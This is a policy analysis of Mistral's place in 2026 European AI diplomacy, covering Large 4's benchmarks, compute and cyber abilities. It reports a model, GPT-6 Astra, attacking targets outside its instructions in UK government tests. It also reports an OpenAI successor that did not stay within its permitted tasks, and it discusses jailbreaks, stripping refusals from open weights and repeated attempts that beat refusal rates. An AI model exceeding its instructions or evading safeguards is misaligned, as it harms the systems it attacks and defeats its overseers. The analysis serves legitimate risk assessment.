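The episode does support Mensch's argument about supply. A second American company was a useful alternative when Anthropic was slow to respond, but it offered less protection against US government restrictions. Chatham House reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Only a developer outside the United States can protect Europe against such restrictions, provided its models are good enough. At a European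 Parliament hearing on 14 July, MEPs questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American models, according to IAPP.

### Four talks in September

In September the debate shifted from who could use advanced models to how quickly companies should build them. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. There is no record of Mistral taking part in this exchange. It could have made the same promise without being invited, and European officials could then have pointed to one European developer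 that had agreed to admit outside evaluators.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. France is a permanent member, and Denmark, Greece and Latvia held elected seats in 2026, so four EU governments could question the two men. The EU itself has no seat. The four governments had this opportunity because of their Council seats rather than Mistral, since France has held its seat since 1945 and the other three countries have no comparable developer.

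Two days later the American government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a bilateral arrangement that includes neither the EU nor Mistral. The incident channel matters most for Europe, because a dangerous failure at an American or Chinese company could affect European hospitals and banks within hours, and European governments would have no right to the warning. The incident reports that the AI Office receives under the AI Act are a partial substitute.

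On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No European company or government signed it. Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's own voluntary Code. The EU had already gone further than the accord, because the AI Act imposes enforceable safety duties on most of the same companies.

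These four events are evidence against the idea that Mistral wins Europe a place in the talks that matter. They are weaker evidence about Mistral's restraint, because none of them produced a binding limit on training or release, so nobody yet had a pressing reason to ask whether the company would observe one.

### Are the warnings self-serving?

Mensch did not accept the premise of the September talks. In May he complained about the "marketing of fear", and in October he made the same charge when he dismissed existential warnings as self-serving. His case is arguable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for most customers also advertises how powerful it is. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* adds an argument that Mistral had used in 2023, that strict rules can protect giant companies from smaller rivals.

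Al Majalla argues that a company's warning can be both self-interested and true. The companies building the strongest models see what those models can do before governments or the public do, so they may understand the danger better than anyone, but they also want to influence the rules. An official who hears such a warning should look for evidence that the company does not control, and for signs that it is willing to lose money over what it says.

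By late September, the UK's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor that did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. That decision suggests OpenAI was not interested only in publicity.

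This evidence supports the warnings about cyberattacks and about models that exceed their instructions. It doesn't establish that AI threatens human survival, the claim Mensch dismissed most firmly. His testimony in May showed that his views on cyberattacks are closer to those of the people he criticises than his phrase suggests.

Anthropic's conduct in June shows how a company's emphasis can follow its interests. It had warned about the danger of Mythos for two months, but it played down the jailbreak once the government used that danger as grounds to take its product away. The two positions are compatible, because a dangerous model can have a minor jailbreak. Mensch has a commercial interest in playing down the danger of AI, since Mistral sells an alternative to American models and its customers might hesitate if they thought all powerful AI was dangerous. But he also has a commercial reason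 to welcome a slowdown that applied only to the leaders, because it would give Mistral time to catch up. His scepticism is therefore probably sincere, or else he expects any limit to apply to Mistral too.

### The holdout argument

Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep models above a certain level of capability off the market, the limit would fail if a company outside the agreement published the weights of a comparable model. If Mistral were able to publish one, Europe could ask for a seat in the talks, access to restricted models or a share in the incident warnings in return for a promise that Mistral would not do so.

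The value of this promise is the number of months it adds to the time the limit works. Suppose the limit lasts T months, Mistral would need g months to reach the forbidden level if it stayed outside, and the fastest other outsider would need h months. The limit works for the shortest of T, g and h without Mistral's consent, and for the shorter of T and h with it.

| Length of the limit | Mistral gets there after | Fastest other outsider gets there after | Months that Mistral's consent adds |
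|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 9 months | No other outsider | 3 |
| 24 months | 9 months | No other outsider | 15 |
| 12 months | 18 months | No other outsider | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two points about Mistral's position. First, while strong Chinese developers are ahead of Mistral and outside an agreement, Mistral's consent makes no difference, because the limit will fail either way. If China joins, Mistral's consent may suddenly matter, so the US–China dialogue, which left Europe out, could do more for Mistral's bargaining power than any European summit has done. Second, a long limit gives bargaining power to developers that could safely be ignored under a short one.

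So Mistral has to be able to reach the forbidden level before the limit expires, and sooner than every other developer that has not agreed to the limit, but it does not have to match the leaders today. If governments set the limit at the abilities of Mythos 5, Mistral would need an open model that could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks, not just recognise flaws that someone else has found.

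Mistral's computing capacity makes this difficult. Suppose a model at that level took 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the AI Act's threshold. The cluster that trained Large 4 can reach the threshold in about a month, so it would need almost eight years. To finish in one year, Mistral would need about eight times as many chips, or 32,000. Better training methods and learning from published Chinese models could reduce the number, but Mistral would still have to expand its computing capacity a great deal or hope for a long limit.

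If the strong form of Mensch's claim in May had been true, Mistral would already have met this condition for the models of that spring. The American government's behaviour suggests that it did not think so, because keeping Mythos 5 from foreigners would have made little sense if anyone could download an equivalent from a French company. Officials may have been wrong, and the order was hasty, but there is no report that they asked France or Mistral to hold anything back.

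Even a capable holdout may struggle to use its position as leverage. If the model is dangerous, publishing it would expose European hospitals and power companies along with everyone else's, so a European government that threatened to allow it would be threatening its own citizens. Other governments might not believe that threat, though they would be more likely to believe it from Mensch because he thinks the dangers are exaggerated. But someone who sees no reason for a limit may refuse it outright instead of asking for something in return, and Europe would then obstruct the agreement without gaining anything from it.

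The US government could also put pressure on Mistral without offering Europe a concession. Mistral trains its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company that has signed the White House accord. Stopping new deliveries would make the expansion to 32,000 chips very difficult, though it would not disable those already in Mistral's data centres. American investors hold less than 30% of Mistral, according to The Decoder's account of Mensch's testimony, so the chips are probably a better means of pressure than the shares.

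The AI Act would give Europe its best way to use a capable Mistral as leverage. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk, so it could promise other governments that a European limit would hold even if Mensch opposed it. In exchange, it could ask for the incident warnings that the American and Chinese governments have so far reserved for each other. It would have to make the offer before Mistral published the model's weights.

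## October 2026: Large 4 and the distance to the leaders

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, its largest and strongest model so far, nicknamed "le Chonk". It published the weights on 29 October, so anyone with the right hardware can now run the model and check Mistral's claims about it.

### A trillion parameters, 5% of them at work

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which it uses only a small share at a time. An ordinary, or "dense", language model runs every token of text through all its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into small networks, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on Mistral's own description of the model, Large 4 has 128 experts, and each token passes through four of these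 and one more expert that processes every token. Despite the name, an expert may specialise in punctuation or a type of word instead of a subject such as law.

The cost of training depends mainly on the active parameters, those used for each token. Mistral's launch post puts these at 49 billion and its technical documentation at 52 billion (Mistral, 2026), a difference of only 6%. At the higher figure, Large 4 needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, which suits a company with few chips. The sparse design saves no memory, however, because the router may send a token to any expert. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up more than a terabyte, and all of Mistral's examples run it on eight graphics processors.

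Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The training took two months, according to Clubic. The training text covered more than 160 languages, including all official EU languages. ixbt.com's *Мистral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that between the preview and the release of the weights, Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers.

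The licence lets users train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. The model is therefore not open source in the usual sense and may not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

### Twenty-six points

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, combines nine of those tests into its Intelligence Index. The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Large 4, in its strongest setting, at 26 points on version 5.0.1 of the index.

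Reports put the best Chinese open-weight models at 32 on version 5, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. These three figures are less certain than Mistral's, because Mistral's results page on Artificial Analysis lists scores only for its own models. The 58 is especially uncertain because Opus 5.5 also scored 58 in September, before version 5 came out, and someone may have copied the old score.

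The order of the models is much better established. Mistral acknowledges that Chinese open-weight models score higher than Large 4 on the index. On the index's earlier version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement archived by the newsletter The Code. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 45 in Artificial Analysis' comparison *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*.

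The gap between two models depends heavily on the version of the Artificial Analysis index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5 by three points, 60 to 63, on an older version. On version 4.3 it trailed by six, 45 to 51. Harder tests lower every model's score, but they can lower the weaker model's more. A Mistral lobbyist and a critic of the company could therefore both quote Artificial Analysis accurately and leave an official with very different impressions.

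Large 4's score of 26 against 57 also does not mean that it is half as capable. The largest office-work test, for example, compares models' answers with each other and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A model rated 400 Elo below another therefore loses only three points on the index, although on the usual Elo scale it would lose about ten out of eleven contests. In coding, by contrast, a single serious error fails the task, so a model that gets nearly everything right may receive no credit.

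The separate categories tell an official more than the total. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculated them from Artificial Analysis's results in early November:

| Category | Large 4's score out of 100 | What the tests involve |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40.6 | Long business projects, tasks across several office programs, questions about long documents |
| General | 31.7 | Factual knowledge, admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer, difficult academic questions |
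| Coding | 18.9 | Changes to real open-source software, tasks at a computer's command line |
| Science | 13.0 | Scientific research on a computer, unsolved-style problems in physics |

The index consists mostly of English text, so the 160 languages and the model's ability to interpret images add little to Mistral's score.

Large 4 is still a very large improvement for Mistral. Medium 3.5, the best of its earlier models scored on version 5, gets 5 points. That score also makes it harder to believe the strong form of Mensch's claim to the National Assembly in May that Mistral's models could find the same flaws as Mythos, unless he meant an unreleased model.

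The additional training in October improved the model's efficiency much more than its ability. The preview scored 25 and took about 40 minutes and cost $4.21 per task. The released model scored 26 and took 20 minutes and cost $2.06 per task. The Tribune quotes Mistral as expecting "large and rapid improvements in the weeks and months to come", but the model's score on this index rose by one point in the first three weeks.

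Mistral also says, correctly, that Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model, but this lead may not last long. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 20 for Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. The name "Mini" suggests that a larger version may follow.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model must complete using a computer's command line, with an automatic test to check whether it succeeded. Artificial Analysis runs each model on every task three times. The benchmark is useful for judging risk because it measures whether a model can complete a long technical job alone, which is also what an attacker would want from it.

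Mistral reported 28.3% for the Large 4 preview. Artificial Analysis measured 42% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, at high effort. So Large 4 solves many tasks that a fairly recent American model can't, but about nine fewer of the 66 tasks than GLM-5.3. With so few tasks, chance could easily move Large 4's or GLM-5.3's score by five or six percentage points.

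After the extra training, Mistral claimed first place among open-weight models on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, the other coding test in the index. That claim is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis's results. Raschka's coding score of 18.9 weights FrontierCode at 60% and Terminal-Bench at 40%. If the released model had matched GLM-5.3's 42% on Terminal-Bench, its FrontierCode score would be (18.9 − 0.4 × 42) / 0.6, or 3.5%. It could then lead on both tests only if every other open-weight model scored below 3.5% on FrontierCode.

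More likely, Mistral compared the models using a different harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. A model can do much better with one harness than another, and Artificial Analysis changed its harness for this benchmark in September. Mistral's claim may be true with its own harness but not with Artificial Analysis's. Artificial Analysis's results are the better guide for comparing developers, because it does not sell any of the models.

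### How many months behind?

A gap in months is easier to use in diplomacy than a gap in points, because it shows how long a limit on advanced models would hold before Mistral could exceed it. The simplest way to measure it is to find the most recent leading model that Large 4 matches and count the months since that model's release. Version 5 of the index is too new for this. In early November only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a score on it, so most of last year's leaders are missing.

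Anthropic's Fable 5, launched in early June, scored 50 in the older rankings (version 4.3), five points above GLM-5.3. Large 4 is behind GLM-5.3 in version 5. If it would also be behind GLM-5.3 in version 4.3, Large 4 had not caught up with Fable 5 by October, and Mistral was at least four months behind Anthropic.

A rough extrapolation suggests a longer delay. The best score on version 4.3 rose from 50 in June to 53 at the beginning of September, about one point a month, and then to 58 by late September, which raises the average since June to 2.3 points a month. If these two rates are extended backwards from June, the leaders would have passed GLM-5.3's 45 points between January and early April, six to nine months before Large 4. Because Large 4 is somewhat weaker than GLM-5.3, Mistral is probably between six months and a year behind on general ability. But progress comes in jumps, and if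 Fable 5 was an unusually big one, the delay could be nearer to the minimum of four months.

The delay seems shorter for office work. Artificial Analysis set the Elo scale of its business-project test by giving GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in the spring, a rating of 1,000 at medium effort, which is worth 25 points out of 100. If Large 4 had scored only 25 on this test, it would have needed to average 64% on the other two to reach its 40.6 for office work. GLM-5.3 scored 62% and 11% on those two. Large 4 has therefore almost certainly passed GPT-5.5 on business projects, although GPT-5.5 was not running at full effort.

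Mistral has been about this close to the leaders before. *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives that model 129 points on a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ranks it 11th of the 93 models Epoch was tracking at the time. According to Epoch, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place with about 126 points for roughly a year from March 2023. No developer therefore reached 129 before about March 2024, which means Mistral was at most about eight months behind in November of that year. Large 4 has brought the company back to a similar distance after a much weaker period, but there is no sign that it is gaining on the leaders over the long run.

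The leaders have also released new models since October. By 18 November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google had another version of Gemini 4. Some of the strongest models are not on general sale. Clubic notes that when Large 4 appeared, Google was reserving Gemini 4 Argon for selected cyber-defence experts and Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to organisations it had checked. These restricted models are the ones governments argue about, and Large 4 is probably further behind them than behind the models anyone can buy.

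### How much compute Large 4 took

Mistral has not published Large 4's training compute, but anyone can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or from one another. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 35% is a reasonable utilisation for a large training run. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds. The estimate is 3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5.18 × 10^6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

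| Assumption | Training compute | Compared with the AI Act threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 times |
| Utilisation of 45% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 times |
| Utilisation of 20% | 9.8 × 10^24 | Just below |
| 45 days instead of 60 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 times |
| 45 days and utilisation of 20% | 7.4 × 10^24 | 0.7 times |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 times |
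| Three more weeks of training at the same rate | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.3 times |

The last case is an upper limit for the reinforcement learning in October, because that kind of training usually uses the chips less efficiently and Mistral may have used only some of them.

The amount of training text provides a separate check on the main estimate. At six operations per active parameter per token, that estimate implies about 55 trillion tokens, more than the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. Mistral may have used some text more than once, or the chips may have worked less efficiently than the estimate assumes. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because the chips must keep sending tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. With 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the utilisation about 25%. Large 4 stays below the threshold only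 if Mistral used fewer than about 32 trillion tokens.

Large 4 has therefore probably crossed the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but not by enough for a regulator to be certain from outside. News.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how the model is classified. Mistral must know the actual training compute, and the AI Office can ask for it.

Large 3, the predecessor, was a more doubtful case. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which are less than half as fast as Blackwell chips. The new cluster is about three times as powerful.

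Large 4's training run is still small next to those of the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 29 times the main estimate for Large 4, and between 15 and 68 times the other estimates in the table. At the same rate, Mistral's 3,800 chips would need almost five years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training took.

IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to add 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips near Paris. If Mistral used all of them to train one model, at the speed and utilisation assumed above, they would match Grok 4's total in about 16 months. But Mistral also needs chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

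Mistral trails the leaders by much more in compute than the gap in months suggests, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, and later developers can copy those methods. Mistral can therefore follow the leaders while spending far less money. But a company that depends on others' methods is poorly placed to overtake them, so European officials should not expect Mistral to be the first to discover a new danger.

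### A cyber lead that depends on refusals

Mistral makes its boldest claims for Large 4 in cybersecurity. According to its launch post, the model is among the five best in the world on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds and repairs flaws in real software. Mistral later reported a score of 51% for the released version.

One test in the index asks the model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then fix it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused to do the task.

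A score on such a test is the share of tasks a model attempts multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. A model that would solve 95% of the tasks but attempts only 2% of them scores about 2%. Large 4's lead therefore shows that it refuses fewer tasks than its American rivals, but not that it is more capable. The rivals' scores don't measure what they could do with refusals switched off, which is what a government worried about an attacker needs to know.

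Refusals by other models may also affect the ranking on the whole index and partly explain Large 4's place among the top five. If an index averaged three tests equally, a model that could solve 80% of the tasks in each but refused one test completely would score 53%, hardly more than Large 4.

Mistral is right that refusals matter to security teams. Engineers often have to prove that a flaw is real before repairing it, and a model that refuses to help is useless for that step, however capable. The June suspension also gave organisations another reason to want a model they can run themselves. But security teams that Anthropic or OpenAI have vetted can get versions with fewer restrictions, so they can choose between Large 4 and a stronger model that also allows this work.

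Chinese developers reached a similar level first. Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a related test in which a model must confirm flaws by triggering them. The tests differ, so this does not show that GLM-5.3 is better, but it weakens the case that Large 4 gave defenders or attackers something they could not already get from an open-weight model.

Large 4 also solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a collection of puzzles from security competitions. The organisers of such competitions often publish the solutions, so some may have been in the training text. Each exercise is also designed to have an answer, while someone searching a bank's software does not know whether there is a flaw to find.

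None of these results shows that Large 4 can find unknown flaws as Mythos did. Showing that would require comparing the models on the same unexamined software, with the same time and budget and with the American models' refusals switched off. Mistral has not published such a comparison.

### Is "near-frontier" a fair label?

Mistral meets the plain definition of a near-frontier developer, but whether it is usefully close to the frontier depends heavily on the task.

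| Task | Large 4 | Compared with others | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to an object in an image | At or near the top | Mistral claims a lead over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but one of its charts shows a tie with Astra | Mistral |
| Coding, in blind comparisons | Second place | Behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of three Chinese open-weight models | Mistral |
| Fixing software (DeepSWE) | 62% | One point ahead of GLM-5.3 | Mistral |
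| Finance (Finch) | 67% | Level with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mistral |
| Legal work (Harvey) | 15% | Best of the open-weight models, but low | Mistral |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 28.3% | GLM-5.3 scored 42% | Mistral for Large 4, Artificial Analysis for GLM-5.3 |
| General ability (Intelligence Index) | 26 | Well behind the American leaders and behind the best Chinese open-weight models | Artificial Analysis |

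Large 4's strongest results come from Mistral, which chose the tests and the rival models. Its account of the blind coding comparison does not mention GPT-6 Astra, so Large 4 may have placed second only among the models Mistral included. Independent results put the company lower. Such a gap is normal for a product launch, and Mistral warned that the preview's figures were preliminary, but the independent scores are a better guide for diplomats.

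The label is fair for office work and reading images, where Mistral is a credible alternative supplier. A ministry that replaced an American model with Large 4 would probably notice a difference mainly in the most difficult tasks, and might accept that in exchange for control over its own data.

The label is too generous for long technical jobs and scientific research. These abilities matter most when governments discuss models that could run an attack or help develop a weapon with little human guidance. Large 4 scores lowest on them, and GLM-5.3 is already ahead on command-line work. It is unknown how Large 4 compares at finding undiscovered flaws.

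The delay of six months to a year puts Large 4 roughly level with the leading models of late 2025 or early 2026, before Mythos Preview and the American order that cut off its successor. Mistral's engineers can explain to officials from experience how a model of that generation behaves and fails, but they have probably not yet trained one like those that alarmed governments in the spring.

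## October and November 2026: what governments learn from Mistral

Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights 23 days later. In between, it gave a version with lighter moderation and extended cyber capabilities to selected outsiders, whom it described as cybersecurity leaders, approved partners and public authorities. Those three weeks were a good opportunity for officials to learn something from Mistral that the rest of the world could not.

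### Who tested Large 4

Mistral's launch post did not name the public authorities, but press reports identify one of them as ENISA. According to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (15 October 2026), a spokesperson said that ENISA was testing how well Mistral's models could find, repair and exploit flaws in computer systems.

That report does not name the models. The date suggests the Large 4 preview, but ENISA could also have been working with Mistral's older open-weight models, which it could use without permission. Mistral later said only that ENISA was testing open and closed models to better understand their cyber capabilities, according to news.at. So an EU agency was studying Mistral's models before the release, but it may not have had the special version.

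Mistral said testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve the released model's performance, CNA reported. The company also credited three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Both explanations could be true, since testers can find tasks a model fails at and the developer can then train it on similar ones. Mistral also acknowledged that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. But neither ENISA nor any other authority has published its findings, so outsiders cannot link any particular change to what officials found.

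Better performance is also an odd result for a government safety test. If officials helped Large 4 find software flaws more reliably, they helped everyone who later downloaded it, including attackers. It would be more useful for AI risk diplomacy to know whether a test led Mistral to remove an ability, strengthen a safeguard or reconsider the release.

The timetable left little room for reconsidering. According to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*, Mistral announced at the launch that it would publish the weights on 27 October. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* adds that the release was to follow the security tests. Mistral had therefore set a date before it had the results, and there is no sign that it had decided which results would lead it to keep the weights private. It released them two days late, and there is no public indication that an authority had asked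 for the delay.

Three weeks is enough time to run many automated tests, which may take only hours or days, but it is short for measuring how much a model helps a skilled attacker, because that requires people to work on realistic problems with and without the model. Still, Mistral gave officials a chance to test Large 4 while the company could still change it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told reporters that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

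### What the refusal rate measures

Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests, the highest rate it has measured for an open model. News.at describes this as the refusal rate for malicious cyber requests, while ixbt.com describes it as an average over three public tests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). ixbt.com is probably more accurate because it names the tests. They cover fraud, harassment and other harms as well as hacking, so the average doesn't measure cyber safety alone.

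JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT test how a chatbot responds to harmful requests. AgentHarm tests whether a model with tools will carry out a harmful task in several steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body without a model of its own, helped develop AgentHarm and so supplied Mistral with a way to test models.

Large 4's average refusal rate of 96.6% across the three tests could hide a weak result. If the model had refused every request in two of them, it would have refused 89.8% in the third. That would matter a great deal if the third test were AgentHarm, because a model that carries out a task can do more damage than one that only describes it.

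People who want to misuse a model can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.966^k, which is about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Some of the answers that get through will also be useless. The calculation only shows why a high refusal rate may not stop a patient attacker.

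Mistral also promotes Large 4 as a model that will do security work its American rivals refuse. The model could do this work and still have a high refusal rate if it can tell defenders from attackers, as the company says its safeguards do. But a security engineer who has to prove that a flaw is real and a criminal who wants to use it may make almost the same request. An official would need to know how Large 4 handles such ambiguous requests, which tests made mostly of plainly harmful requests don't measure.

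### Protections that stay behind

A developer can protect a hosted model by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring customers so that it can close suspicious accounts. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Mistral warned that the protections on its hosted service do not automatically come with a downloaded copy and that organisations running Large 4 themselves must provide their own.

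Anyone with the weights can also weaken the model's trained refusals by training it further. ITPro has reported that open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all showed serious flaws when testers tried to bypass their safeguards, though its account of Large 4 does not say that model was among them.

Mistral offers people who host their own models a replacement for some of the missing filters. Shieldstral, which Mistral has released with open weights, is a separate model that checks text and images. The operator gives it instructions, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. Shieldstral calculates a raw score for "yes", y, and another for "no", n, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

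safety score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

If the raw score for "yes" is two points higher than for "no", the result is 0.88. An operator that blocks scores above 0.8 would stop the content, while one that blocks only scores above 0.95 would let it through. A ministry can therefore see how the filter works and decide how strict it should be. But the filter protects only systems whose operators install it, so it helps against a careless employee or a hostile customer but not against an attacker running the model privately.

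Officials who test Large 4 through Mistral's hosted service learn how safe it is for Mistral's customers. To judge what an attacker could do, they need to test the weights without the filters, preferably after further training to weaken the refusals. The version with lighter moderation came closer to that test than the public preview did. Since 29 October, any government with enough hardware has been able to run the full test without Mistral's help.

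### The committee, the armed forces and the Élysée

Mistral had access to French officials long before Large 4. Mensch and Cédric O joined the prime minister's AI committee in 2023, and it delivered its report in 2024, according to Mitk.am. They were therefore advising the French government while Mistral was campaigning against the EU's rules for foundation models.

The committee is also the most plausible route for Mistral's advice to have reached French diplomats. Anne Bouverot, whom Macron later made his special envoy for the Paris summit, chaired it with the economist Philippe Aghion. She could have heard from Mensch how developers train and test models and used this in preparing the summit. If she did, France still did not press for the shared risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

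The committee did not depend on Mistral for its expertise either. Another member, Gaël Varoquaux, had supervised Mensch's doctorate. Bpifrance also knew the field before it invested in Mistral. Its deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, recalled that the world then had a few hundred credible experts and that the bank had a good idea who some of them were, including Mistral's founders.

The French armed forces have a closer working relationship with the company. On 16 December 2025, their ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement that lets various military and affiliated bodies obtain its generative AI tools, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, supervises the work. It also conducts joint research with the company on robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data, according to Mistral's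 *French Ministry of Defense* (2026).

Officials can learn much more from joint research than from a chatbot licence, because the ministry's engineers see which methods fail and how much work it takes to adapt a model. But the published list of subjects does not include tests for dangerous capabilities. The military also has good reasons to keep the results secret, so diplomats may never see them, let alone share them with Japan or Brazil.

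Other governments can get a similar relationship by signing a contract. Luxembourg, which has no comparable developer, formed a strategic partnership with Mistral in June 2025 that involved the prime minister and the ministries for defence, digitalisation and research. This supports the claim that Mistral helps Europe as a whole, because knowledge could spread beyond France. It also suggests that a government can learn from a developer as a customer, even if the company is based abroad.

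Mistral's best-known connection is to President Macron's office. Mitk.am reported that dozens of officials and people in the French technology industry attributed much of the company's rise to its privileged relationship with Macron. When Mistral announced its partnership with Nvidia in June 2025, BNP Paribas, Orange, the railway company SNCF and the defence group Thales had already expressed interest in taking part. Jensen Huang told Mensch on stage that Macron had worked hard for him.

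Most of the reported benefits of this relationship went to the company, and the state may learn little in return. In 2025, reports that Apple was discussing a deal with Mistral caused panic at the highest levels of government. Two advisers said the French embassy in the United States and the Élysée had to ask Mistral whether the reports were true. The company eventually replied that there had been no discussions "at the highest level". If the president's office had to ask about a possible takeover, it probably could not count on hearing promptly about a failed safety test.

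The relationship also depends heavily on Macron, whose second term ends in 2027. His successor may be less interested in the company or prefer to keep it at a distance. Written procedures for testing models and reporting incidents would be more likely to survive a change of president.

### What else could teach officials the same things

| Kind of knowledge | What Mistral can offer | Where else officials can find it | What would be hard to replace |
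|---|---|---|---|
| Training practice | Choices about data, failed runs, the cost of adding an ability | Former employees of other developers, public research, Chinese technical reports | Recent experience of a large training run inside the EU |
| Model behaviour | Early tests and advice on unexpected results | Chinese open weights, American models that ENISA can use | A version that Mistral can still change |
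| Safeguards | Tests with filters on and off, reasons for each design | American developers' safety reports, public tests, Shieldstral | Experience of protecting an open-weight model before release |
| Incidents | Misuse on its hosted service, internal failures | American companies' incident reports, police and security firms | Records of how people misuse a European service |

Governments can learn the most from Mistral about training practice. France had some experience before Mistral existed, because in 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM processed about 366 billion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 176 × 10^9 × 366 × 10^9, or about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The main estimate for Large 4 is 44 times as high. Problems that hardly matter at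 BLOOM's scale can stop a run at the larger one, and few people in Europe outside Mistral have dealt with them recently.

The AI Office could use this experience when it reads other companies' Model Reports, but only if it hires people who have it or can consult them regularly. A minister will not learn how to judge a report by meeting Mensch twice a year.

Mistral's advantage is much smaller for model behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports Artificial Analysis Cyber Index scores of 56 for the Chinese open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 50 for the Large 4 preview. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is about a third of Large 4's size, also scores 50. A European agency that wants to know what attackers can do with a free model should therefore start with the Chinese ones, which it can run on isolated computers without asking anyone.

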